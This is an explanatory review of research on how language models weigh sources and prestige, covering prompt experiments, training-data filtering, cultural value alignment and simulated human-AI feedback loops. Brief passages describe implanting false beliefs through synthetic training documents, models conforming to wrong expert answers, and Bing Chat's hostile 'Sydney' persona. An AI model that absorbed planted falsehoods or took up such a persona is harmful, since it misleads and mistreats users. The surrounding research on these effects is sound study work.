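Models also respond to content, whoever it comes from. In 2023, Acerbi and Stubbersfield had an early version of ChatGPT retell stories in chains, as in the game of telephone. According to a summary in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), ChatGPT showed biases similar to people's, including towards gender stereotypes and information about threats, social life and biology. The summary also mentions another 2023 study in which models, unlike people, had a strong bias towards factual information.

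Work on newer models has mostly examined how they judge claims rather than what they keep when retelling a story, so it doesn't show whether these biases have lasted. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), for example, found that models' preferences for particular sources could sometimes completely override the effect of the content, and that simple instructions often didn't prevent this.

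In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed models that can read images screenshots of news articles in which only the masthead had been changed. When they asked one model whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source", its average response was equivalent to a 99.8% probability of "yes" under the New York Times masthead and about 1% under the National Enquirer masthead.

The researchers then paired each masthead with two versions of each article, one citing named people and public records and the other relying on anonymous sources and sensational language. The masthead had about 1.8 times as much influence as sourcing quality. On average, respected outlets still got a "yes" with badly sourced articles, and tabloids got a "no" with well-sourced ones.

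Liao and Cao's question was about the news source, so it was sensible for the model to go by the masthead. When they asked instead whether the article cited specific sources, the model's answers depended on the text and hardly at all on the masthead. Telling the model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet also reduced the masthead's advantage by 89%. The masthead's effect shows that the model associates outlets with their reputations, but it is weaker evidence that the model will accept a bad article because of where it appeared.

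The publication's name influenced five of the seven models tested more than the article's sourcing did. Neither the author's name nor an authority cited in the text outweighed the sourcing in any model.

### Choosing papers by their credentials

Asking a model to recommend a research paper is a better test, because the user wants the paper that best answers a question, not a verdict on its publisher. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose one paper from a list of ten. The list gave each paper's title and abstract, along with credentials such as its venue, its citation count, and its authors' records and institutions. The researchers then swapped the credentials of high-ranking and low-ranking papers without changing the titles or abstracts.

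The swap changed 39.2% of the recommendations. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the models ran on default settings, which usually include some randomness. The share of recommendations that went to each group of papers is more informative.

| Real standing of the papers | Share of the list | Share of recommendations with real credentials | Share with swapped credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
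| High | 30% | 52.1% | 32.5% |
| Middle | 30% | 20.8% | 29.0% |
| Low | 20% | 11.8% | 20.2% |
| Recent | 20% | 15.3% | 18.3% |

High-ranking papers lost nearly all their advantage when they lost their credentials, which suggests that credentials and content had comparable influence. If only credentials mattered, the low-ranking papers should have become the favourites, and if only content mattered, the shares should have stayed the same.

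Giving a middle-ranking paper outstanding credentials had less effect. Overall, the models chose these papers only about 6% more often than expected by chance, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than that. The swap changed 22% and 25% of these two models' recommendations, compared with 63% of a small Llama model's.

In a pilot study with three small models, the conference or journal was the most influential credential, and the authors' institutions had almost no influence once the researchers controlled for the other credentials.

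Models' explanations were a poor guide to whether prestige had influenced their recommendations. When Jinadu and colleagues firmly instructed the models to ignore prestige, the share of explanations that mentioned it fell from 31.6% to 7.6%, but the share of recommendations that changed with the credentials fell only from 44.2% to 31.4%. A milder instruction made the three commercial models change their recommendations slightly more often. Schuster and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they asked models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the reply significantly contradicted the preference the model had shown when using the sources.

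### When deference is a mistake

Anyone who can't check a claim has good reason to consider who made it, and a model is often in that position. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability m, an adviser does so with probability a, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the probability that the adviser is right is

a(1 − m) / [a(1 − m) + m(1 − a)]

If the model is right 80% of the time and the adviser 90%, the adviser will be right in about 69% of their disagreements, so the model should defer. If the adviser is right only 70% of the time, that figure falls to 37%, and the model should keep its own answer.

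Several of the experiments above can't show whether models defer too much. Kumar and Chopra counted only questions that the model had already answered correctly, so a source could only lower its accuracy. Mammen and colleagues had physicians endorse wrong answers as often as right ones, which real physicians presumably don't do, and the model had no way to detect this. These experiments show that a false endorsement can easily mislead a model, but a model that ignored real physicians would often do worse.

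A better test uses sources whose reliability researchers have measured. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans held some opinion in a given year. They then told each model that a particular news site had given a different figure, and asked again. They chose 132 real sites so that some were popular but unreliable and others were reliable but little known.

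The models did barely better than chance at changing their answers more for reliable sites than for unreliable ones. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, although neither had much. This is some of the best evidence that models have a prestige bias in the strict sense, because they responded more to how many people read a source than to how often it was right. It also suggests that the bias can be weak when the source is an ordinary news site that nobody has described as verified.

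Newer and larger models were better at accepting claims that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at telling good sources from bad. Several simple instructions helped, including asking the model to rate the source's reliability before answering.

Models can distinguish reliable from unreliable sources to some extent. In Liao and Cao's study, one model's responses to eight outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with professional ratings, though eight outlets are too few for a precise estimate. The model still rated the Daily Mail more highly than the professionals did. Errors can also follow a political pattern. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compared three older models' ratings with those of NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites. The models tended to misclassify right-leaning outlets as unreliable, and centrist and left-leaning ones as reliable.

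### Spiritual and scientific testimony

Nobody can calculate an adviser's accuracy on questions that have no agreed answers, so a model has to judge the adviser by something else. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) examined how six models treated claims about spirits and other things that people can't check for themselves.

In one experiment, Guan used vague New Age statements that an earlier study had attributed to either a particle physicist or a spiritual leader. People in 24 countries had found the statements more credible when they were attributed to the physicist. In a sample of their ratings, the physicist averaged 4.34 on a seven-point scale and the spiritual leader averaged 3.69. Guan tested each model twice, once answering as itself and once playing the original participants. The models rated the spiritual leader higher in ten of the twelve tests and showed no real difference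 in the other two.

When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, keeping them meaningless, the models favoured the physicist in ten of the twelve tests. The models therefore gave more credit to a speaker whose role matched the language of the claim, rather than treating scientists as authorities on everything. However, Guan used only two statements of each kind, so other wording might give different results.

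Another experiment tested whether a good record in one subject made a source more influential in another. Two people in a fictional village forecast the river's level for 20 weeks. One was right 18 times and the other 10. Each then endorsed some natural and some spiritual explanations for local events. For example, a summer fever might come from goat pens or from the spirits of a burial ground.

The models rated how likely each explanation was to be true, from 0 to 100. In five of the six models, natural explanations scored 18 to 30 points higher when they came from the better forecaster. For spiritual explanations, the difference was never more than 6 points, partly because the models initially gave them almost no credence. But when Guan asked the models to answer as residents of a village where spirits were real, the gap between natural and spiritual explanations remained in four of those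 five models.

The woman with the wedding invitation may mistakenly trust her assistant about family duty because it was right about her taxes. If a model treated moral claims like spiritual ones, it would not accept a source's moral claims just because the source was right about other subjects. But Guan did not test moral claims, which a model may rate as much more plausible than claims about river spirits.

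### When the claim is a moral one

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) report the clearest test on moral questions. They gave four models yes-or-no questions from three datasets, one of which consists of short moral scenarios, each with an official answer. Before the model answered, they told it what a group of experts, friends or other language models had answered. The group was always unanimous but right only half the time. The table shows how often models gave the same answer as a group of nine that was wrong.

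| Type of question | Nine human experts | Nine other language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning in several steps | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Models gave wrong answers more often on the moral questions partly because they already disagreed with the official answers more often. The effect of the expert label is the difference between the two columns, about 25 percentage points for the moral questions and 21 to 24 for the others. Conformity can't explain the effect, because both groups had nine members who all agreed.

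Nine friends had about as much influence as nine language models, so being human was not enough to make a source influential. In a second experiment, models were shown opposite answers from one human and one language model. When this led a model to change its answer to a moral question, it moved towards the human's answer 81% of the time if the human was an expert, but only 28% of the time if the human was a friend. Models changed their answers on only about 13% of moral questions with an expert and 10% with a friend.

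The moral questions also had official answers, which makes them more like factual questions than the one about the cousin's wedding. It isn't obvious who would count as an expert on the wedding question, since a professor of ethics, a priest and a family therapist might all qualify and could give different advice.

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a larger effect that is harder to interpret. Models changed their moral judgments in nearly every case after reading that leading ethicists at Harvard, Oxford and Stanford disagreed with them. But the prompt combined famous universities, a named philosopher, a principle to follow and a supposed consensus, so prestige was only one of several possible influences. The prompt also included a question about how the model "would" revise its judgment, which encourages a change whoever the ethicists are.

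Two other studies show that factors besides prestige can easily change a model's moral judgment. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave eight models 78 dilemmas and attributed the same position to the user, to another AI or to the model's own earlier answer. Models were generally more influenced when told the position was their own, which looks more like consistency than respect for a source. In simulated group discussions, the more capable models kept their position when a majority disagreed with them but changed it when everyone did. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' verdicts on personal conflicts also shifted when the person telling the story reported what others thought, and that models assigned slightly more blame to people who defended their own conduct.

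Wang and Koch's results also suggest that findings about facts may not apply to morals. On moral dilemmas, models readily moved towards opinions close to their own but much less towards distant ones. In the same test with factual questions, three of the four models showed no clear effect of distance. A bishop who is slightly stricter than the model about missing weddings might therefore influence it more than a bishop of equal standing who thinks missing one is unforgivable.

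In all these experiments, a source influences a model only while its name and opinion are in the prompt. If the woman pastes in the bishop's letter, it may change the advice she gets, but it won't change what the assistant tells anyone else. To influence many people this way, the bishop's view would have to appear in their prompts too, as it might if search tools fetched the same well-known page whenever someone asked about missing a wedding.

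## How prestigious sources gain weight in training

What a model learns from a bishop's writing during training can affect the advice it gives everyone, while a letter pasted into a prompt affects only that conversation. Respected sources gain extra weight in training mostly because developers select them or other people quote them. There is little evidence so far that models learn more from a text because its author is respected.

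### How filters choose what a model reads

Developers collect far more web text than they want to use, so they score each page with a small program called a quality filter and discard the low-scoring pages. One way to build a filter is to train it to tell two sets of text apart. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a study of training data, combined 200,000 examples of reference text, such as Wikipedia articles, with 200,000 ordinary web pages. The researchers deleted the headings "See Also" and "References" from the Wikipedia articles so that the filter would rely more on a page's subject than on its layout.

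The choice of reference texts can make a filter favor prestigious sources. OpenAI's reference texts for GPT-3 included web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. *AboutMe* (2024) examined several filters, including one that used pages cited by Wikipedia as reference texts. Upvotes and citations are second-order cues, since they show how other people treat a page.

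In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the GPT-3 filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers to see whose writing it scored highest. It gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas. Each effect was small, but they add up. The researchers estimated that moving from an entirely rural county to an entirely urban one adds about 7 points out of 100, raising the share of adults with degrees from 20% to 60% adds another 2.4, and quadrupling house prices adds another 2. Together, all the school and neighbourhood characteristics explained only 14% of the variation in scores.

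Subject and style affected the scores more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, so most personal advice about weddings would lose points. Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. The scores had little to do with accuracy, as reliable and unreliable news outlets scored equally well.

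Many developers now have a language model grade a sample of pages, then train a small filter to imitate its grades. These filters also respond to style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. Depending on the filter, about 5% to 7% of the pages went from rejection to acceptance. Part of the error came from the grading model. When people graded 100 pages by the same instructions, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's on a five-point scale, although the researchers had picked pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting.

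Developers also decide how many times a model sees each page that passes. The AI company Reflection explains its choices in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November. It sorted English web pages into 20 tiers of quality, discarded the bottom 11 and repeated the best of the rest up to about twice. Other developers use different rules:

- For *OPEN-1B* (2026), developers started with a collection that others had already filtered for educational value, and kept only the top quarter or so.
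- For *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), they repeated the best tiers several times and left out the large middle tier altogether.
- For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), they assumed that their smaller sources were of high quality and repeated them six times.

A model's makers choose all of this, and their choices affect the model even if it has no preference for respected sources. The makers may not be following prestige either, because they often keep whichever rule produces the better model. Reflection's filter needed about a quarter less computing power than the *DataComp-LM* filter to reach the same performance on general web text. In tests for *Olmo 3* (2025), repeating the better pages more often worked better than just discarding the worse ones.

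*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that filters improve models largely by removing bad pages, so resemblance to the reference texts may not be what makes filtering useful. In some cases, a model trained on filtered web pages did better than one trained on the reference texts. "Bad" here does not mean immoral, since most of the harmful sentences examined in *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) remained after quality filtering.

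### Texts that other people repeat

A source can also gain weight when other writers repeat its views, even if developers do nothing to favor it. Suppose a collection has 1,000 pages of equal length, and an archbishop wrote ten of them, all about family duty. Columnists, bloggers and other clergy quote or paraphrase him in passages that add up to another 40 pages. Although he wrote only 1% of the pages, his views fill 5% of them. Developers could produce the same 5% by repeating his ten pages five times and keeping the total amount of text fixed. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) calculates a source's share of training this way, multiplying its share of the unique text by the number of repeats.

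The archbishop's words gain more weight in the model only because they appear more often in its training data. Prestige may still be the underlying cause, since people may quote him because they respect him. In that case, the model picks up the result of their prestige bias without having one of its own.

Quotation may also affect a model's answers more broadly than exact copying. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on AI-written documents that all supported the same false claim, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of kinds. Variety made little difference on direct questions about the claim, but it made the model much more likely to apply the claim elsewhere, for example when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. A view of family duty that appears in sermons,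 advice columns and forum posts might likewise affect more of a model's answers than one essay repeated word for word.

Developers remove many exact and near copies before training. Reflection discarded about half of its English, science, mathematics and code web text this way. But its method compares sequences of words, so it probably keeps an article that paraphrases the archbishop's view.

Developers disagree about whether heavy copying is a sign of quality. *LLM360 K2* (2025) points out that people repost well-regarded articles, but standard legal notices also appear millions of times. *K2-V2* (2025) nevertheless weighted pages by their number of copies, giving a weight of 3 to pages with two to five copies and 10 to those with more than 1,000. *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) found that frequently copied pages were often better, but *FineWeb2* (2025) found that the most copied pages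 were generally worse.

The K2-V2 rule builds a weak second-order cue into the training process. It reduces a thousand-to-one lead in copies to about ten to one in training. In Morgan and colleagues' formula, that would be a prestige sensitivity of about a third (1,000 to the power of ⅓ is 10), far below the level at which one source takes over.

### Learning which sources to trust

In principle, a model could also learn more from some sources than others when it sees them equally often. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with sources that had no reputation at all. Each source was just a tag, a random string of letters at the start of a statement. The experiment had four steps:

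1. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz".
2. They trained a model on questions and answers about the aliases ("What did xyz do?" "Queen"), mixed with tagged statements about who each alias was. Statements with one tag always fitted the answers, and statements with the other never did.
3. They trained the model on new statements about new aliases. This time the statements were correct under both tags, and there were no questions to check them against.
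4. They asked the model about the new aliases.

The model answered more accurately about aliases that had appeared with the reliable tag. The two sets of statements differed only in their tags, so the earlier training must have changed how much the model learned from each source. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because the model had learned something about how to learn without anyone designing it to. The effect was small, first becoming noticeable in a model with a billion parameters and growing stronger in larger ones.

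One possible explanation is that, after the first round of training, reliably tagged statements and the related questions tended to change the network's parameters in similar directions, so learning a statement also improved the answers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this tendency but could not establish that it caused the effect. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) instead describes the result as a kind of inference about which source's statements best explain the rest of the model's training data.

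On either account, the model was responding to a record of accuracy, which is different from prestige bias. One result comes closer to prestige. When the tags were right or wrong 95% of the time instead of always, the model relied more on a statement's tag than on whether that statement fitted the answers. It could therefore learn a false statement because the tag was usually reliable. But in another test, the model learned more from statements with a new tag than from those with the reliable one, which the researchers could not explain. The gap between the two original tags may come more from the model discounting the unreliable source than from it favoring the reliable one.

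Slocum and colleagues came much closer to testing prestige itself by making several versions of their documents supporting false claims. One version mentioned famous, credible people and institutions, another mentioned believable but fictional ones, and a third left out all names and signs of credibility. The model accepted the false claims about equally in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced acceptance somewhat on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the effect may not have come from a loss of authority.

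This is the best evidence available on whether an author's standing matters in training, and it counts against prestige bias. It is not conclusive, because the claims were about facts rather than moral questions, and all 40,000 documents supported the same claim. That much agreement may have left little for a famous name to add, whereas respected and obscure authors often disagree on real moral questions.

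### Labelling text with its source

A model can learn to trust a source only if it can tell which texts came from it, and ordinary training data often omits this information. Some developers now add it. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), researchers put each page's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training. They left the domains out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them.

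The labels can make training more efficient. According to *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens (words or parts of words) to do as well as an ordinary model did with 100 billion. Labels giving a page's quality or topic didn't help. The follow-up *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that sufficiently detailed quality scores worked about as well as addresses, and that using both gave no further gain. Labels can also do harm. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that they made models worse at identifying the kind of text from a short sample.

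The practice has reached large released models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports labelling each training text with its type, language, subject and source.

An address helps a model predict a page's text because it indicates what is coming. A page from a recipe site, for example, probably contains a list of ingredients, whatever the site's reputation. So none of these results shows that a model believes respected sites more. But a model can learn reputations from labels. According to Krasheninnikov and colleagues, *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that a model answered questions about useful documents better if a fixed string marked those documents in training. "Useful" documents were those on subjects that came up often. A label could therefore give extra weight to sources on much-discussed subjects, even if those sources were no more accurate than others.

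### Raters and written principles

Norms can enter a model more directly in post-training, where the raters' view of family duty can affect the model even if few web pages share it. The answers they compare normally all come from the model itself, so none has a more respected author. Raters may still prefer an answer that sounds authoritative or mentions a respected institution. If they do, the model would learn to produce such answers because of the raters' prestige bias.

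Written principles depend even more on the makers' choices. Anthropic based some of the principles in its 2023 constitution for Claude on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights and others on Apple's terms of service. The Declaration's standing may well have been a reason to include it, but training doesn't require the model to respect the United Nations, and a principle taken from Apple's terms can shape answers in the same way.

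A finished model's norms can then affect the training data of later models, since developers use finished models to grade web pages. If post-training has led the grader to give higher grades to balanced, impersonal prose, the next model's training data may include fewer pages of angry, personal writing by ordinary people.

### Whose values result

Researchers can compare a model's values with a country's by asking the model questions from international surveys. Tao, Viberg and colleagues put ten such questions to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023; final version 2024). They used the answers to place each model on a map of values in 107 countries and territories. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which emphasise security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance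 and gender equality.

All five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The table shows the straight-line distance on the map from GPT-4o to each of several countries, first when the researchers asked it to answer as an average human being and then as someone from that country.

| Country | Distance as an average human | Distance as someone from there |
|---|---|---|
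| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Andorra | 0.21 | 2.26 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Average of all countries | 2.42 | 1.57 |

Naming the country helped in 71% of cases with GPT-4o, but it made the model much less like the Finns it had resembled by default.

The models consistently favoured self-expression but differed in how secular they were. GPT-3 was near the world average, and GPT-3.5-turbo was considerably more secular. Tao and colleagues suggest that the human raters OpenAI used for the later model may have contributed to the shift. They acknowledge that this is speculation, since the training data and methods may have changed in other ways too.

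Newer models show a similar bias when they give advice. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared the responses of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini to ten personal dilemmas with survey results from ten countries. Overall, the advice was more individualist than the population's values, especially for Nigeria. The bias was stronger on marriage and gender roles, so a woman in Lagos who asked about missing a cousin's wedding might find the models more accepting of her staying home than her neighbours would be. For Japan, the advice was less individualist than the population's values, apparently because the models reproduced an old stereotype of the country instead of matching current survey answers. The bias also reversed on dilemmas about authority at work.

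Measurements like these depend on the method. Tao and colleagues warn that a model's survey answers may not predict how it behaves in ordinary conversations. An average can also hide disagreement within a country, so some researchers compare the whole spread of answers, as *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Other studies, such as *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), also examine whether a model's values vary with its size, the language of the question and the country where its developer is based.

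### Why a match with Western values is not enough

A model can end up near a country on the map without having learned much from its people, let alone deferred to them. GPT-4o matches Finland and Andorra, but hardly anyone would suggest that it learned its values from Andorrans. A match with Western or educated people therefore doesn't show that models defer to them because of their prestige.

Frequency could explain much of the pattern. English web pages made up 35% of Beam's pretraining text, and pages in all other languages made up 5%. Training went through each English page about one and a half times on average, but covered less than three-quarters of the available text in other languages. A model trained on that mixture would probably lean towards the values of English speakers even if it treated every sentence alike.

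The same applies to education. In a hypothetical country, a third of adults are graduates. Half of the graduates think it is fine to miss a cousin's wedding, compared with 20% of everyone else, so 30% of all adults think so. If graduates write 80% of the country's online text, and people write what they think, that view will appear in 44% of the text. A model that reproduced the text exactly would be 14 percentage points more permissive than the population because graduates write more.

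Filters, raters and written principles could have a similar effect. The survey could too, because Tao and colleagues asked their questions in English.

### An experiment with matched texts

To test whether models have a prestige bias in training, researchers could train them on the same texts attributed to different authors. The texts should concern a question on which models have no firm view, such as whether someone may keep a dead relative's voice messages from the rest of the family. Half would argue that the messages should be shared and half that they may stay private, and both halves would match in length, style and quality of reasons.

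The authors would have to be invented, because a model already associates real names with particular opinions. Other training texts would establish their standing by describing how people invite some of them to speak, seek their advice and quote them with admiration, and ignore the others. These texts would not mention whether any author had been right about anything.

One model would then learn from texts in which the admired authors favour sharing and the obscure ones favour privacy. A second, identical model would learn from the same texts in the same order, with the names swapped. The researchers would then ask both models about the voice messages without mentioning any author. If the first favoured sharing in 58% of its answers and the second in 46%, swapping the names would have made a difference of 12 percentage points. Exposure and argument quality could not explain this difference,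 because both models would have seen the same arguments equally often. The researchers would need to repeat the training several times to rule out chance.

Admiration might still signal accuracy to the models, so a further version should include authors who have an excellent record on factual questions but no admirers. It could also test what the models do as well as what they endorse, for instance by having them draft a message to a family that wants the recordings, and check whether any effect survives post-training.

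Finally, the researchers could repeat the obscure authors' texts more often in training until the admired authors lost their advantage, which would measure how much repetition it takes to offset prestige. If 5% more exposure were enough, an author's standing would matter much less than the filtering rules that already include some pages twice and leave others out.

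## Simulations of people and language models learning from each other

If people take up norms from assistants and then write about those norms online, developers may train later assistants on that writing, so each side learns from the other. Researchers have studied this loop mostly through simulations. These suggest that a norm could spread widely and become hard to dislodge, but most either assume that people defer to assistants or produce the same result without including prestige.

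### A worked illustration

This example is hypothetical and simpler than the published models. Suppose that 30% of people think an early apology is enough to excuse missing a cousin's wedding, and that 90% of assistants' answers support this view. Let h be the share of people and m the share of answers. In each round, people move a fraction a of the way towards the assistants, and updated assistants move a fraction b of the way towards the people:

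h′ = h + a(m − h)

m′ = m + b(h − m)

If a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, one round raises support among people from 30% to 36% and lowers it among answers from 90% to 87%. The total b·h + a·m never changes, because whatever one term gains, the other loses. Once the two shares are equal, they must therefore both be

(b·h + a·m) / (a + b)

where h and m are the starting shares. That gives 70%. If people move more slowly, with a = 0.02, both sides settle at 47%.

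The number a combines exposure with deference. A value of 0.10 could mean that everyone reads an answer in each round and has a 10% chance of adopting its view, or that a fifth of people read one and have a 50% chance. Both lead to 70%, so we can't tell from the outcome whether respect for assistants had any effect.

The norm can also spread without making people more alike. Two people picked at random would disagree about 42% of the time whether 30% or 70% of people support the norm.

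### When people keep views of their own

People in this example have no settled opinion to return to. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, added one, although their model concerns writing style rather than morals. Each writer has a preferred style that never changes, and is also drawn towards the assistant's style. If r is the writer's preference, q is the assistant's final position and λ is the pull of the assistant, the writer ends up at

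(1 − λ)r + λq

To apply this to norms, suppose two cousins have lasting views on how strong the duty to attend family weddings is, one at 30 out of 100 and the other at 70. Each gives equal weight to their own view and the assistant's (λ = 0.5), and the assistant starts at 80. The table shows the views the cousins end up with.

| Assistant | First cousin | Second cousin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, never updated | 55 | 75 | 20 |
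| Shared, retrained on both cousins' writing | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Personalised, with two-thirds of each update from its own user and one-third from the shared average | 35 | 65 | 30 |
| Personalised, with updates only from its own user | 30 | 70 | 40 |

With retraining, the assistant's starting position eventually stops affecting the result, whereas in the earlier example its effect was permanent. The shared assistant moves from 80 to 50, the average of the cousins' lasting views. The cousins still end up closer together than their own views would place them, and no less alike than they would be without retraining.

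This depends on people's preferences staying fixed. An adult's sense of family duty may be stable enough, but children who grow up consulting assistants could form their lasting views partly from the assistants' answers.

### How a belief could lock in

Feedback can also make people more certain without giving them any new information. Suppose a woman tells an assistant what she thinks about family duty, and a later version learns from her and others like her. If she then takes its agreement as independent support, she counts her own opinion twice. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that such double counting could make one set of beliefs dominant and persistent, which they call lock-in.

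Their mathematical model has one assistant and N − 1 people, all estimating an unknown number. People make their own noisy measurements and combine them with the assistant's estimate, which already includes theirs. The assistant gives each person's estimate a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the assistant's a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means accepting the other's stated confidence in full. The group becomes certain of a wrong answer if

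(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Below this threshold, new measurements eventually correct the group, but above it the repeated opinions grow faster than the evidence. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 exceed the threshold. Qiu and colleagues note that lock-in still isn't automatic in a population of millions, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows.

The weight λ₂ is the closest thing in the model to prestige, but it could equally represent trust that the assistant has earned by being accurate. The model also requires a correct answer that the group can fail to reach. Only the unjustified growth in confidence carries over to norms.

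One remedy is to track where opinions came from. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tested models trained to do this, using a simulated loop in which people repeated an AI's reports without adding evidence. Drift and related errors fell by an average of 65% to 77% for Qwen models and 79% to 91% for Phi models.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small GPT-4.1 model played people discussing four political and social questions. In each round, they consulted an "expert", played by another copy, whose opinions only summarized theirs and added no knowledge. On all four questions, the simulated people's opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the expert, so the simulation shows what could happen if people defer and doesn't test whether real people would.

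Their evidence from actual use is mixed. They analysed about 838,000 conversations from a website that gave people access to OpenAI's models, and measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to a new version. When they followed the most active users and controlled for user identity, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

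Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops happened. A new version might attract different questions. The measure also records which ideas people bring up, so it could fall even if their opinions stay just as far apart.

A clearer case of something passing from a model to people and back is "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered later models' training data. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney spread because it was strange and got a lot of attention, so it is a better example of content bias and exposure than of prestige.

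### Cooperation under one model's judgement

A norm that spreads through assistants could also change how people treat each other. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help another person, and asked whether the potential helper was good or bad. Nearly all the models judged it good to help someone with a good reputation and bad to refuse, but their judgments differed when the other person had a bad reputation.

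The researchers put these judgements into a simulation of 100 people who could give something up to provide someone else with a benefit five times as large. Some always helped, some never did, and some helped only people with good reputations. People tended to copy whichever strategy earned more. The table compares four standard norms. Under all four, helping someone with a good reputation earns a good reputation, and refusing to help them earns a bad one.

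| Norm | Helping a bad person | Refusing a bad person | Encounters in which people helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern Judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image Score | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Most models' norms fell between Image Score and Simple Standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B's came close to Stern Judging, and its advantage depended on everyone agreeing about who was good. When people held private opinions, its norm led to almost no cooperation, because someone who refused to help a person they considered bad could look to others like they were refusing a good one. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, close to Image Score, did moderately well in both settings.

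When Pires and colleagues told the language models they tested to maximise cooperation, the models moved towards Image Score, a norm that sustains less cooperation than Simple Standing when reputations are public.

These differences matter only if people accept the judgements. In the simulation, everyone consults the same model and fully adopts its verdict, so the results show how much the differences would matter if assistants had that much influence.

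### Skills, variety and chains of learners

Simulations of skill learning depend less on blind deference, because learners can see who does well. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI could help individuals while slowing a culture's progress in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*. In their model, each generation tries to copy its most skilled predecessor. Most learners fall short, by an average amount related to α, but their results vary by an amount set by β, so a few surpass the person they copied.

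If everyone copies the same person, the best of N learners can expect to improve on that person by about

β(ln N + 0.577) − α

Variation therefore matters more in a large population, where there are more chances of an exceptional result. Zhong and colleagues compared people who use AI for suggestions with people who let it do most of the work. In one comparison, using AI for suggestions reduced α by 20% and β by 5%, while letting it do most of the work halved both. The table applies these reductions to a hypothetical group of 1,000 learners with α = 5 and β = 1.

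| Use of AI | Average learner, compared with the person copied | Best learner, compared with the person copied |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| For suggestions | −3.5 | +3.1 |
| To do most of the work | −2.2 | +1.2 |

Handing work over to AI gives the average learner the best result, so people who copy successful neighbours will take up the habit. But it leaves the next generation with a less impressive person to learn from. After 18 generations in the researchers' simulation, the group that used AI for suggestions overtook the group that handed work over. Using AI for suggestions could survive competition from the other habit only if people learned mainly within their own group, which kept the more immediately rewarding habit from spreading everywhere.

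All of this works through success bias, since learners look for the highest skill. But there is no agreed way to score a norm of family duty, so there may be no equivalent of an exceptional learner whose improvement everyone recognises. Zhong and colleagues also acknowledge that the model has little empirical support so far.

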